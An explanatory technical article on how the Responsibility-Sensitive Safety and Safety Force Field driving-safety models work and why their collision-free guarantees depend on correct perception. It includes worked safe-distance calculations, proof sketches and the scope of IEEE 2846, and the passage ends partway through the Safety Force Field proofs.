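# Formal driving-safety rules and their dependence on correct perception: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the Safety Force Field and their extensions

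## What a driving-safety rule model is and what it takes as given

A driving-safety rule model is a set of mathematical rules for driving, with a proof that a car that obeys them will not cause a collision if certain assumptions hold. The two main ones are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, and the Safety Force Field (SFF), which the chip maker Nvidia presented in 2019. The rules constrain one car, called the ego vehicle. All other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene are called road users, and the ego vehicle cannot control their behaviour.

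Researchers want a formal proof of safety because road testing would take too long. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that the public would want machines to do a thousand times better. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles. Even then the evidence would be weak, because by their bound, a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has at least a 13 percent chance of driving a billion hours without any. The testing would also have to start again after even a one-line change to the planning code.

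Mobileye split the problem into sensing and decision-making. Engineers can test the sensors offline, against recordings for which they already have the right answers, because what a camera records depends only a little on how the car then drives. Decisions are harder to test offline because other drivers react to them, so Mobileye offered a proof for the decisions. From the start, then, the proof covered what the car does with its picture of the road, and the quality of that picture was left to statistical testing.

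### Sense, plan, act

An automated car is usually described as working in three stages. Sensing builds a description of the surroundings from camera, radar and lidar signals (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), often combined with a detailed map. Planning chooses what to do, such as following the car ahead, changing lanes or stopping. Acting turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

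The first stage passes the second a world model, which is the software's list of surrounding objects with their types, positions and speeds. In the version Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, the list has two parts. The static part includes lanes, kerbs, speed limits, rights of way and anything that blocks the view. The other part includes things that can move or change, such as vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, cones, a police officer directing traffic or a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* notes that designs differ in how much raw sensor data they pass along with the list. The RSS rules need only lanes, priorities, positions, speeds and the limits assumed for each object's motion.

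Some developers replace the separate stages with a single "end-to-end" network that goes from sensor data to driving, a trend that a Waymo executive criticised as risky in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's own robotaxis use a design between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the components exchange learned numerical codes and can be trained as one system, but the model also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and the elements of the road, which allows safety checks while the car is driving. (Waymo calls the whole learned model a "world model", which is a different use of the term.) A rule model needs at least some explicit output of this kind, because its rules have nothing to apply to if a network goes straight from pixels to steering without producing objects.

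The entries in the list are estimates. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who is standing still. The software has no direct access to that fact, so it uses an image and some radar returns to compute either a single best guess or a spread of probabilities over what the pedestrian may be doing. On the road, nobody is there to check the estimate against the truth.

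Learned software does much of this work, and uncertainty enters at every step of its development and use. Engineers start with a concept such as "pedestrian", whose boundaries are unclear (a child on a toy scooter may or may not count). They collect recordings that cover only some of the situations the car will meet. Human labellers mark the pedestrians in those recordings, and they sometimes disagree or make mistakes. Engineers then train a network, but exactly what it has learned remains uncertain. In service, the sensors have limited range and resolution, the pedestrian may be far away or half hidden by a van, the street may look unlike any in the training data, and the camera may have shifted in its mount since it left the factory. Czarnecki and Salay argue that a good score on a test set resolves only part of this uncertainty, because the score is only as reliable as the test set is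 representative of the road.

### What the rules do with the list

Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, released an open-source implementation of RSS that shows the division of labour clearly. The library receives the object list and checks whether the gap between the ego vehicle and each object, lengthwise and sideways, is large enough. Where a gap is too small, it works out the required response. It then merges the responses to all the objects into one set of limits on the car's acceleration, forwards and sideways. The planner can issue any command within those limits, and a further step trims any command that exceeds them.

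The library contains no detector. Intel lists how to get good enough sensor data among the things that RSS "is not about". It leaves the user to write the code that turns sensor data into the object list and the code that turns the limits into driving commands, and the proof covers neither.

SFF plays much the same role in Nvidia's design. *Eliminating Collisions with Safety Force Field* (Ng) describes it as an independent supervisor that checks the controls chosen by the main driving system or a human driver and overrides them when they are unsafe. SFF also starts from what the perception software supplies. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines SFF's input as the vehicle's understanding of its surroundings and its output as a set of acceptable actions.

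### A guarantee with conditions

The theorem behind a rule model guarantees that no collision occurs if other road users stay within the assumed limits, the world model is right, and the car carries out its commands. When others misbehave, a weaker guarantee holds under RSS: a collision may happen, but the ego vehicle will not be responsible for it.

The models' developers state the conditions for safety. Writing for Intel, Weast (2020) says in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that there should be no accidents if the vehicle accurately perceives other road users, they keep within their foreseeable worst-case behaviour, and nothing else in the vehicle fails. Ng's conditions for SFF are that all road users comply with the model and that perception and vehicle controls stay "within expected design margins".

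Designers have to assume some limits on how other road users behave. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on all four sides, cannot avoid a collision if they all close in. If RSS allowed for unlimited braking by the car in front, it would have to treat every car in front as already stationary, and normal traffic would be impossible. Designers therefore choose a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. One German regulation, for instance, permits an automated lane-keeping system to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The car's own brakes must also deliver at least the deceleration used in the proof, which a burst tyre or an icy road may prevent.

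Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction for logicians and software scientists, describes each RSS rule as a safety condition C, such as "the gap to the car ahead exceeds so many metres", paired with a response P, such as braking at a certain rate after a short delay. By the rule's theorem, whenever C holds, carrying out P from that moment leads to no collision. This is useful because C depends only on current positions and speeds, so the car can answer a question about the future by checking C now.

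Let s be the true state of the road and ŝ the car's world model. The theorem is about C(s), but the car can compute only C(ŝ). The guarantee therefore applies to the real road only if C(s) is true whenever C(ŝ) is true, which the mathematics of braking distances does not establish. This condition is weaker than perfect perception. Weast gives the example of an object fifty metres off the side of the road that the sensors fail to register. The error does no harm because the rules would have required no different action. Whether the condition holds still depends on cameras, radar and trained networks, and the evidence for it has to come from measuring them.

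### Four ways for the list to be wrong

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sort perception errors into four kinds.

The first is a missed object. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes may cross an unlit road without appearing in the list. The rules set limits separately for each object in the list, so they set none for her, and the planner can continue at full speed.

A ghost object is the reverse, a list entry for an object that isn't there. For example, a steel plate over roadworks may return a strong radar echo and appear in the list as a stationary car, so the ego vehicle brakes for it. Weast treats this braking as a matter of comfort as long as the drivers behind keep their distance, whereas the RSS paper counts hard braking at speed with a car close behind as a danger. The RSS paper's view seems safer, given how many drivers follow too closely.

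Another kind of error is a wrong measurement, where the software detects a real object but gets its position or speed wrong. Even a small error can change how the car should respond. In an example from the RSS paper, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and another vehicle is stationary 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the ego vehicle must immediately start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If it is on the hard shoulder, the ego vehicle doesn't need to brake hard. The two positions are five metres apart, an error of about 3 percent of the distance.

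The last kind is a wrong meaning, where the software lists an object in the right place but misinterprets it, for example by recording a red traffic light as green. In RSS the colour of the light determines which route has priority, so the mistake changes what the rules require. Nvidia's engineers kept traffic lights out of the SFF calculation partly because they did not want basic collision avoidance to depend on reading them correctly. SFF still depends on telling pedestrians from cars, because it assumes different emergency behaviour for each.

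### A false assumption is not a faulty proof

A theorem of the form "if A, then B" remains true when A is false, but it no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the car in front brakes harder than the assumed maximum, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident", though strictly the proof is still valid and only its assumption has failed. The same is true of perception. Suppose the rules require a gap of 40 metres, the true gap is 35, and the world model puts it at 45. The software compares 45 with 40, correctly finds no violation and does not intervene. If the car ahead then brakes hard and the two collide, the proof is still valid, because it assumed that the gap was measured correctly.

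A faulty proof would be a different problem, in which a step does not follow from the ones before it, and someone could find the error by checking the proof alone. Hasuo observes that the published RSS proofs are ordinary mathematics which no computer has checked, and that human error is easy to imagine in the more complicated driving scenarios. The proofs also treat each scenario separately, so a situation for which nobody has written a rule falls outside the guarantee without contradicting it.

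The proof assumes correct perception, so checking it more carefully, even by machine, doesn't make the car more likely to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. If the car hits her because it failed to detect her, the crash doesn't refute the proof, because that assumption was false.

Separate standards cover some of these assumptions. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and software bugs in cars, while IEEE 2846 covers the behaviour of other road users and specifies what kinds of bound a rule model must include. In its overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable when it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A companion review collects measured values, with maximum pedestrian speeds ranging from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running. Regulators can debate these values, and the chosen value is then used directly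 in the safe-distance formula. The basic RSS formula has no corresponding term for perception error, and the scope statement on IEEE's working group page (*WG*) excludes prediction and perception errors from the standard. A developer could therefore meet IEEE 2846 in full without providing any evidence that the car's object list matches the street.

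## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the rules, the proof and a worked example

The bounds that IEEE 2846 calls for go into formulas like those of RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based on an idea from negligence law. They first ruled out a stronger aim, absolute safety, under which no accident could ever follow from a car's action. The boxed-in car on the motorway has no action that meets this standard, and a car can avoid being boxed in only by staying in the car park. Courts don't hold human drivers to that standard either. Tort law imposes a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. What counts as reasonable is vague, differs between societies and becomes clearer case by case, usually after a crash. RSS sets out one interpretation of this duty in advance, as mathematical rules.

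The interpretation had to match human judgement about who drove badly. It also had to let the car make progress. A car that changed lanes only into gaps so large that nobody else had to adjust would be careful enough, but it would hold up traffic in most countries. Finally, engineers had to be able to verify that a car complies. This is difficult because a move that looks harmless now could lead much later to a crash that is the car's fault, and no computer can search every possible future.

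RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that other drivers give you, and never take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

Most of the RSS paper turns these rules into definitions, which is harder for some than for others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated RSS into a formal logic of obligation but left out rules 4 and 5, which they found too vague. Rule 3 was also difficult, because if it only forbids taking the right of way, all the cars at a crossroads can obey it by waiting forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added an obligation on the group to let somebody go.

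### The safe distance behind another car

Rule 1 has the simplest mathematics. The ego vehicle follows another car along a single lane, and neither car reverses. Four parameters describe the worst that the ego vehicle has to allow for:

- ρ, its response time
- a_accel, the hardest it might accelerate during the response time
- a_min,brake, the weakest braking it will apply after that
- a_max,brake, the hardest braking it expects from the car in front

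The gap is safe if the ego vehicle would avoid a collision even when all four turn out as badly as possible. The car in front brakes at a_max,brake until it stops, while the ego vehicle accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes at only a_min,brake. Let v_r be the speed of the ego vehicle, which is at the rear, and v_f the speed of the car in front. The smallest safe gap from bumper to bumper is

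d_min = [v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)]+

The first two terms are the distance that the ego vehicle covers before it reacts, which is v_r ρ at its current speed plus ½ a_accel ρ² because it may be speeding up. By then its speed is v_r + ρ a_accel, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed. The formula subtracts v_f² / (2 a_max,brake), the distance that the car in front travels while it brakes, because the ego vehicle can use that stretch of road. The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result, which occurs when the car in front is much faster, counts as zero.

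Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 3 m/s², a_min,brake = 5 m/s² and a_max,brake = 8 m/s².

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at current speed | 25 × 0.5 | 12.5 m |
| Extra from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 m |
| Ego vehicle's braking distance | 26.5² / (2 × 5) | 70.2 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 25² / (2 × 8) | −39.1 m |
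| Safe distance | | 44.0 m |

At this speed, 44.0 metres is about 1.8 seconds of travel. Just over half of the distance, 23.4 metres, comes from assuming that the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle brakes at only 5 m/s². Travelling at a steady speed during the response time adds 12.5 metres. The remaining 8.1 metres allow for the possibility that the ego vehicle was accelerating when the trouble started, and so was moving faster when it began to brake.

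The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but this is enough to rule out an earlier collision because, in the worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. In that case, the front car loses speed faster than the ego vehicle at every moment until it stops. Once the ego vehicle is the faster of the two, it therefore stays faster, and the gap shrinks until both are stationary. Hasuo reaches the same conclusion by going through the four ways in which the two speeds can change. The argument needs a_min,brake to be smaller than a_max,brake. If the ego vehicle brakes harder than the car in front, the gap can be smallest partway through the braking, where the formula doesn't check it.

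### The inductive proof

A situation is dangerous once the gap is smaller than d_min, and the ego vehicle must then make a proper response. For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_accel. After that it must brake at a_min,brake or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction over time. It starts when the ego vehicle first sets off, which it may do only with a safe gap. The vehicle can't have hit anyone from behind before it moved. The inductive step starts from any later moment at which the gap is safe and no collision has happened. If the gap stays safe forever, there is no crash, because two cars can't touch without first coming too close. Otherwise, the gap first becomes too short at some moment t_b. The ego vehicle then starts its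 proper response, and by the definition of d_min it will not reach the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than a_max,brake. Eventually either the gap becomes safe again, or the ego vehicle stops and waits until it can safely move off. Both cases lead to another safe moment with no earlier collision, from which the same step applies again.

In the example, the ego vehicle can follow at 60 metres indefinitely. When the gap closes to 44.0 metres, it has half a second to respond and must then brake at 5 m/s² or more. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as the formula assumes it can from the same moment, and the two cars stop with a gap of exactly zero. Engineers who want a margin for errors in the measured distance have to add it themselves.

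Hasuo extends the argument from one rule to a whole drive. A drive contains no collision if, at every moment, either some rule's safety condition holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the condition held. It is difficult to show that a real car drives this way, because its planning software is too complicated to verify and nobody has written rules for every situation. Hasuo gets around this by letting the planner drive while the condition holds and switching to a simple controller, which carries out the proper response, when the condition is about to fail. This protects the car in situations for which a rule exists.

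### Several lanes and oncoming traffic

Two cars in neighbouring lanes can safely drive side by side with no lengthwise gap. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short.

The sideways rule is built like the lengthwise one. The two cars drift towards each other for the response time at a limited sideways acceleration, and then each brakes until its sideways speed is zero. The distance is safe if a margin μ remains between them, because no car holds a perfectly straight line and RSS ignores wobbles smaller than μ. With a response time ρ of 0.5 s, a sideways acceleration limit of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², two cars holding their lanes need about 6 centimetres plus μ between them. If one is already moving towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.3 metres plus μ.

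Who has to act depends on whether the lengthwise or sideways distance became too short last. Suppose a car in the next lane, 20 metres ahead, swerves towards the ego vehicle's lane. The lengthwise distance was already too short, and the situation became dangerous when the sideways distance became too short as well, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways. The ego vehicle is going straight, so it has nothing to correct. If the other driver keeps coming, rule 5 applies. The ego vehicle predicts the other car's path, assuming that car's acceleration stays the same, and looks for a manoeuvre, such as braking or moving over, that avoids the crash without breaking its obligations to anyone else. If one exists, the ego vehicle must perform it.

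For oncoming traffic, both cars must brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. The safe distance is the sum of their full stopping distances. With the parameters of the worked example, and braking of 3 m/s² for the car in its own lane, two cars travelling towards each other at 25 m/s each need 213 metres between them.

RSS measures all these distances along or across the lane. On a bend, it uses coordinates that treat the lane as straight and measures sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width. A car that keeps to the edge of a widening lane therefore counts as going straight.

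### Junctions and traffic lights

Where two routes cross, neither car is clearly ahead of the other, so RSS also considers which one has priority. The distance is safe if the car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route. If it can't, the distance is safe if the car farther from the crossing can stop behind the nearer one, even if the farther car has priority. If neither condition holds, the distance is still safe if the two cars cannot reach the same point at the same time, as when one edges out slowly and the other passes around it. When the ego vehicle can't tell which route another car will take, it must check every possible route.

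A green light only gives a route priority. If a car facing a red light is stuck in the middle of the junction, a driver with a green light must still stop if there is enough room.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a plain-language guide to the rules, concedes that this can lead RSS to put all the blame on the car that had priority, where most people would also blame the driver who pushed in. Mobileye accepts this result because it wants RSS never to clear an automated car that a human judge would blame, and is less concerned about being too lenient on the other driver.

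### One road user at a time

The ego vehicle checks each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit, so computation grows in proportion to the number of road users. Checking every combination of their movements would soon become unmanageable.

This only works if the limits never conflict, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions with that in mind. If the rules also required a driver to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, a driver with a braking car ahead and a fast one behind would have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The actual rules never require a driver to accelerate to get out of another's way.

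Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a car that follows RSS can still help cause a crash between two others. If a car brakes repeatedly for no reason, the driver behind must brake too, and a third driver may run into the second. RSS requires the first car only to avoid its own collisions. In their logic, failing to refrain from bringing about a crash one could have avoided is equivalent to bringing it about, so they conclude that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents. The objection seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't affect the no-collision theorem. The theorem covers only traffic in which everyone complies, and in their example the third driver must have followed too closely or responded too late.

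### Pedestrians

A pedestrian standing in a residential street could start walking in any direction, so the ego vehicle treats every straight line from her position as a possible route. With a response time of 0.5 s, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², she would cover 0.5 m before stopping. The ego vehicle must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her.

Priority changes this a good deal. On a fast road with a pavement, or at a crossing where the pedestrian light is red, the car can drive at normal speed on the assumption that people will stay on the pavement. If someone steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must stop. If someone steps out when the car doesn't have enough room to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

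For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the formula from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gives a safe distance of 5.2 metres with the same parameters, but they state roughly 15 metres, and Mobileye's guide repeats that figure. Leaving out the division by 2 a_min,brake produces a number close to 15, which may be how the mistake arose. The larger figure is more cautious, and the mistake does not affect the proofs.

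### What the car cannot see

Rule 4 deals with road users hidden behind buildings, parked cars or other traffic. The most cautious policy would be to assume that every hidden spot contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed. Mobileye's guide works out what this would mean beside a row of parked cars. A child running out from between them may come into the camera's view when the car is only 0.3 metres short of her path, and stopping from 1 m/s takes more than 0.4 metres. The car would have to pass at less than 1 m/s, slower than walking pace, even five metres out from the parked cars. (This still holds, just, with the corrected figure of 5.2 metres for the child.)

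RSS therefore lets the ego vehicle assume that certain "unreasonable situations" will not occur, such as hidden road users moving too fast. A car joining a main road from behind a building can assume that hidden traffic is travelling no faster than a limit that depends on the road and on who has priority. A car passing a parked bus can assume that nobody hidden behind the bus is moving quickly sideways into the car's path.

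The other kind involves hidden road users who have already broken the rules. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, so the ego vehicle would have to stay 45 metres behind the car in front to be ready for a stationary car hidden just beyond it. Motorway drivers often follow much more closely. The ego vehicle can instead assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If that car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary one, the assumption was false. The ego vehicle must then brake or steer as well as it can, but may still crash.

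The paper and the guide treat the hidden child differently. Under the paper's rule, the car can assume that she will not run out. In the guide, Mobileye clears the car of responsibility only if it braked without first speeding up and its average speed between the child's appearance and the collision was lower than hers. This test is so demanding that a car two metres from the parked vehicles would have to stay below about 11 km/h to be sure of meeting it, assuming the child runs at 10 km/h and the car brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second.

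The occlusion rule does not cover missed detections. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the "exposure time" as the first moment at which nothing blocks the line between the object and the ego vehicle, and the ordinary rules apply from then on. Mobileye adds that for a human driver this holds regardless of when the driver noticed the object. A pedestrian standing in the open is therefore already exposed even if the software fails to detect her. The rules require the ego vehicle to make a proper response, but the software has no information that would trigger one.

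### Never to blame, and never in a crash

RSS comes with two separate promises. The first is that a car that follows the rules will never be responsible for a crash. The second is that there will be no crashes if every road user follows the rules, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

The promise about responsibility is partly true by definition, because RSS defines the responsible party as the one that failed to make its proper response. The substantive task is to show that a car can always comply, in any traffic, and that the definition matches what people mean by responsibility. Hasuo regards this match as something to argue for and not strictly a theorem, because the common-sense rules are informal.

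Mobileye tried to support RSS with a list of 37 pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which cover about 99.4 percent of crashes involving light vehicles. In its guide, Mobileye goes through the types of crash that involve more than one road user, assigns blame by the rules and concludes that the results agree with common sense. It leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects. The exercise is useful as an illustration, but Mobileye itself decided what common sense would say, and the facts of each crash were given in advance, so no car had to work out where the other vehicles were.

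Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a theorem that no crashes occur if all road users follow its rules. When no road users are hidden, the theorem follows from the inductive argument for each pair of cars. To extend it to hidden road users, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if everyone follows the occlusion rule, each will behave as though it could see all the others. Their proof considers two road users with a third between them. The third can see both and keeps a safe distance from both, so the assumption each of the two makes about what lies behind the third is correct. The proof does not cover cases where a building blocks the view, and safety there depends entirely on the assumed speed limits.

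The two promises don't rule out every crash. In the example of the car that swerves and reveals a stationary one, the ego vehicle is not responsible for the collision because it made only permitted assumptions. The swerving driver broke the rules but wasn't part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a crash has no clearly responsible party. Human drivers will keep breaking the rules, and Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents. Mobileye's prediction of a thousandfold improvement over human drivers refers to accidents for which its cars would be responsible.

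### Choosing the parameters

The proof holds for any parameter values that keep a_min,brake below a_max,brake, so it doesn't determine which values to use. Small changes in these values have large effects on the safe distance, as the worked example shows by varying one value at a time.

| Change, with both cars at 25 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 44.0 m |
| The ego vehicle never accelerates during the response time | 35.9 m |
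| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 65.8 m |
| The ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 61.6 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 51.9 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 83.1 m |

Hasuo quotes values from a study of natural driving: a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s². These give a minimum safe gap of 50.4 metres. The gap is longer than in the worked example, even though the car reacts faster, because it brakes more gently.

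Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance, one lane at 25 m/s carries about 1,800 cars an hour with a gap of 44.0 metres and about 1,000 with a gap of 83.1 metres. A low value for a_max,brake gives short gaps and smooth traffic, but the guarantee no longer applies if someone brakes harder than this value.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. The values define what one driver may expect of another, so a company that chose its own could make its cars blameless under the rules by assuming that other drivers will cause very little trouble. The values can vary, since an automated car may react faster and brake harder than a person, and wet or icy roads call for weaker braking. Regulators have been slow to set them. In January 2022, more than four years after the RSS paper, IEEE's working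 group counted only two such assumptions in regulation, both for automated lane keeping. They were the German braking limit for vehicles ahead and a United Nations rule that treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

### What the rules need from perception

The full set of rules requires the world model to supply much more than the one gap and two speeds used in the safe-distance formula.

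| Rule | What the world model must contain |
|---|---|
| Following | The lane each car is in, the gap between bumpers, both speeds |
| Oncoming traffic | The direction of each car, and the permitted direction of each lane |
| Moving sideways | Lane edges and widths, sideways positions and speeds, the full outline of each vehicle (including an open door) |
| Evasive manoeuvres | The acceleration of the other road user, and whether it is responding properly |
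| Junctions | The shape of each route and where routes cross, the routes each car might take, signs, priorities and the colour of traffic lights |
| Car parks and other unmarked areas | Position, speed, heading and rate of turning |
| Pedestrians | The fact that the object is a pedestrian, her position, speed and heading, and whether she is on a pavement, a crossing or the road |
| Hidden road users | Which areas are out of sight, what is blocking the view, and the speeds that are reasonable there |

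The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last, so the software has to track each object over time without confusing it with another. If the parameters vary with the weather, the car must also recognise a wet or icy road.

Some errors in these inputs are small enough for a modest margin to absorb. In the worked example, if the software estimates the front car's speed at 26 m/s when it is really 25, the computed safe distance falls from 44.0 to 40.9 metres. But if the software places a stationary vehicle on the hard shoulder when it is really in the lane, the required gap may disappear altogether, and adding a few metres does not fix that. The same is true of mistakes about priorities, traffic lights and types of object.

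Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues design their planner assuming that its world model represents the surroundings accurately. They address sensing errors separately, with an argument based on redundant sensors.

### What IEEE 2846 took from RSS

IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022, has much in common with RSS. For a car following another road user, developers must assume a maximum braking rate for the one in front, which RSS calls a_max,brake. For road users travelling alongside, they must assume limits on sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. The standard also covers junctions with hidden road users and allows for people who cross against the signal. The working group listed features that the safety models submitted to it had in common. These include definitions of a hazardous situation and of proper responses, and a distinction between the road user who initiates the situation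 and the one who responds, all of which are central to RSS.

The standard does not adopt the RSS formulas, and developers can use other models. It also does not set numerical values. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice that followed in April 2025, gives methods for choosing and validating them.

The 2022 standard is still in force. An amendment, 2846a, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user (IEEE, 2022). In its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) said that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The report lists eight voting companies, including Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox but not Mobileye.

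The amendment excludes perception errors in the same words as the original, and IEEE adds that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard requires a developer to make assumptions about a cyclist who may be hidden behind a bus, but because of the exclusion it has no requirement for a cyclist in plain view whom the software fails to detect.

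## The Safety Force Field: claimed regions of space and time

RSS has separate definitions for following, moving sideways, meeting oncoming traffic and crossing junctions. Nvidia's engineers wanted one rule to cover all of these. Their Safety Force Field (SFF) assumes that every road user has a safety procedure, a braking and steering routine that it can start at any moment and that brings it to a stop. SFF calculates the region of space and time that each road user would need to complete its routine, and road users must act before these regions overlap.

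### Along a single line

Nistér and colleagues start with a car driving towards a wall. Its safety procedure is to brake firmly until it stops. At the speed and braking rate from the RSS example (25 m/s and 5 m/s²), the car needs 62.5 metres to stop. SFF lets it keep its speed until the wall is 62.5 metres away and then requires it to brake. Driving like this would be unpleasant, but SFF leaves comfort to the planner. Nistér and colleagues wanted the weakest constraint that still prevents the crash.

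No car brakes at exactly the planned rate, so the safety procedure requires a minimum deceleration and SFF also assumes a maximum, which should match what is physically possible. If these limits are 5 and 8 m/s², the car will stop between 39.1 and 62.5 metres ahead, after 3.1 to 5 seconds. Its claimed set contains every place it could occupy at each moment until it stops, and every place where it could come to rest. On a graph with distance across and time upwards, the claimed set is a band that starts out as wide as the car is long, leans in the direction of travel and turns vertical once the car has stopped. The wall never moves, so it appears as a vertical strip throughout.

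Two cars heading towards each other at 25 m/s each need 62.5 metres to stop. Their claimed sets touch when the gap is 125 metres, at which point both must brake. Until then, SFF places no obligation on either car.

When one car follows another and both travel at 25 m/s, the front edge of the follower's claimed set comes from braking at only 5 m/s², and the back edge of the leading car's set comes from braking at 8 m/s². The sets touch when the gap is 62.5 − 39.1 = 23.4 metres, and the follower must then brake. The leading car only has to avoid braking harder than the 8 m/s² maximum, because slowing down would shrink the gap.

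The RSS formula gives the same 23.4 metres if the response time is zero. Unlike that formula, SFF still works if the follower is assumed to brake harder than the leader, because it compares the claimed sets at every moment.

Nistér and colleagues deliberately left response time out of the rule. They want a standard to constrain when a car starts to brake, which outsiders can observe, regardless of whether its computer takes a tenth of a second or a whole second to react. A slower system has to send its braking command earlier, so the car's engineers must add distance for the delay. If they assume the same worst case as in the RSS example, half a second of delay with acceleration of 3 m/s², they get the same 44.0 metres.

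### Adding steering

On a real road, the claimed set is a volume, with two dimensions for the ground and one for time. Nister, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application from the same four Nvidia engineers, define it in symbols. A road user's state x consists of its position y, its direction d and its speed v. Two controls change the state, acceleration a and steering b:

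dx/dt = (v d, v b d⊥, a)

The three entries are the rates at which position, direction and speed change, and d⊥ is the direction at right angles to d. The simplest safety procedure sets b to zero, so that the car goes straight, and keeps a between two negative values, which in the running example are −8 and −5 m/s². Let o(x) be the area of ground that a road user in state x covers. The claimed set is then

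C(x) = {(p, t) : p is in o(X(t)) for some path X that starts at x and follows the safety procedure}

The pair (p, t) belongs to the claimed set if the road user might cover the point p at time t while carrying out its procedure. The area o(x) can include a margin of empty space around the vehicle.

The developer chooses the braking limits. In one example from the patent application, a car travelling at 60 mph stops within three seconds under the harder braking profile and within four under the gentler one, which correspond to average decelerations of about 8.9 and 6.7 m/s².

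The steering part of the procedure should reduce sideways movement as quickly as possible. In a car park, this can mean driving straight ahead or holding the steering wheel still. On a motorway, it means following the lane or, for a car in the middle of a lane change, lining up with the road. A pedestrian who isn't paying attention can have the "procedure" of running in any direction as fast as she can, so her claimed set spreads out in every direction, limited only by her running speed. Like RSS, SFF adds imaginary road users where real ones may be hidden. One example in the patent application is a person between two parked cars.

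### The rule and the safety potential

SFF's single rule is that every road user must apply its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before its claimed set overlaps another's and for as long as the two sets overlap.

Nvidia measures "at least as good" with the safety potential, a number for each pair of road users that is positive when their claimed sets intersect and zero otherwise. Developers have some freedom in how to define it. One option from Nistér and colleagues is to measure how long each road user would have kept moving after the two claimed sets first meet, and add the two times.

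Suppose the gap between the two oncoming cars has shrunk to 120 metres. If both now brake at 5 m/s², they meet after 4 seconds, one second before either would have stopped. The safety potential is therefore 2 seconds. Each car is still moving at 5 m/s when they collide, which is its braking rate multiplied by the one second it still needed to stop, so a higher potential goes with a harder impact.

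SFF evaluates an action by calculating how a small change in the controls would affect the potential. It permits the action if the potential improves by at least as much as it would under the safety procedure. The "force field" is the gradient of the potential, which measures how the potential changes with the car's position, direction and speed.

### Two proofs

Both proofs use the fact that a road user's claimed set does not grow while it applies its safety procedure. Suppose the car at 25 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for one second. It covers 22 metres, slows to 19 m/s, and will then stop between 44.6 and 58.1 metres from where it began braking. This range lies inside the original range of 39.1 to 62.5 metres.

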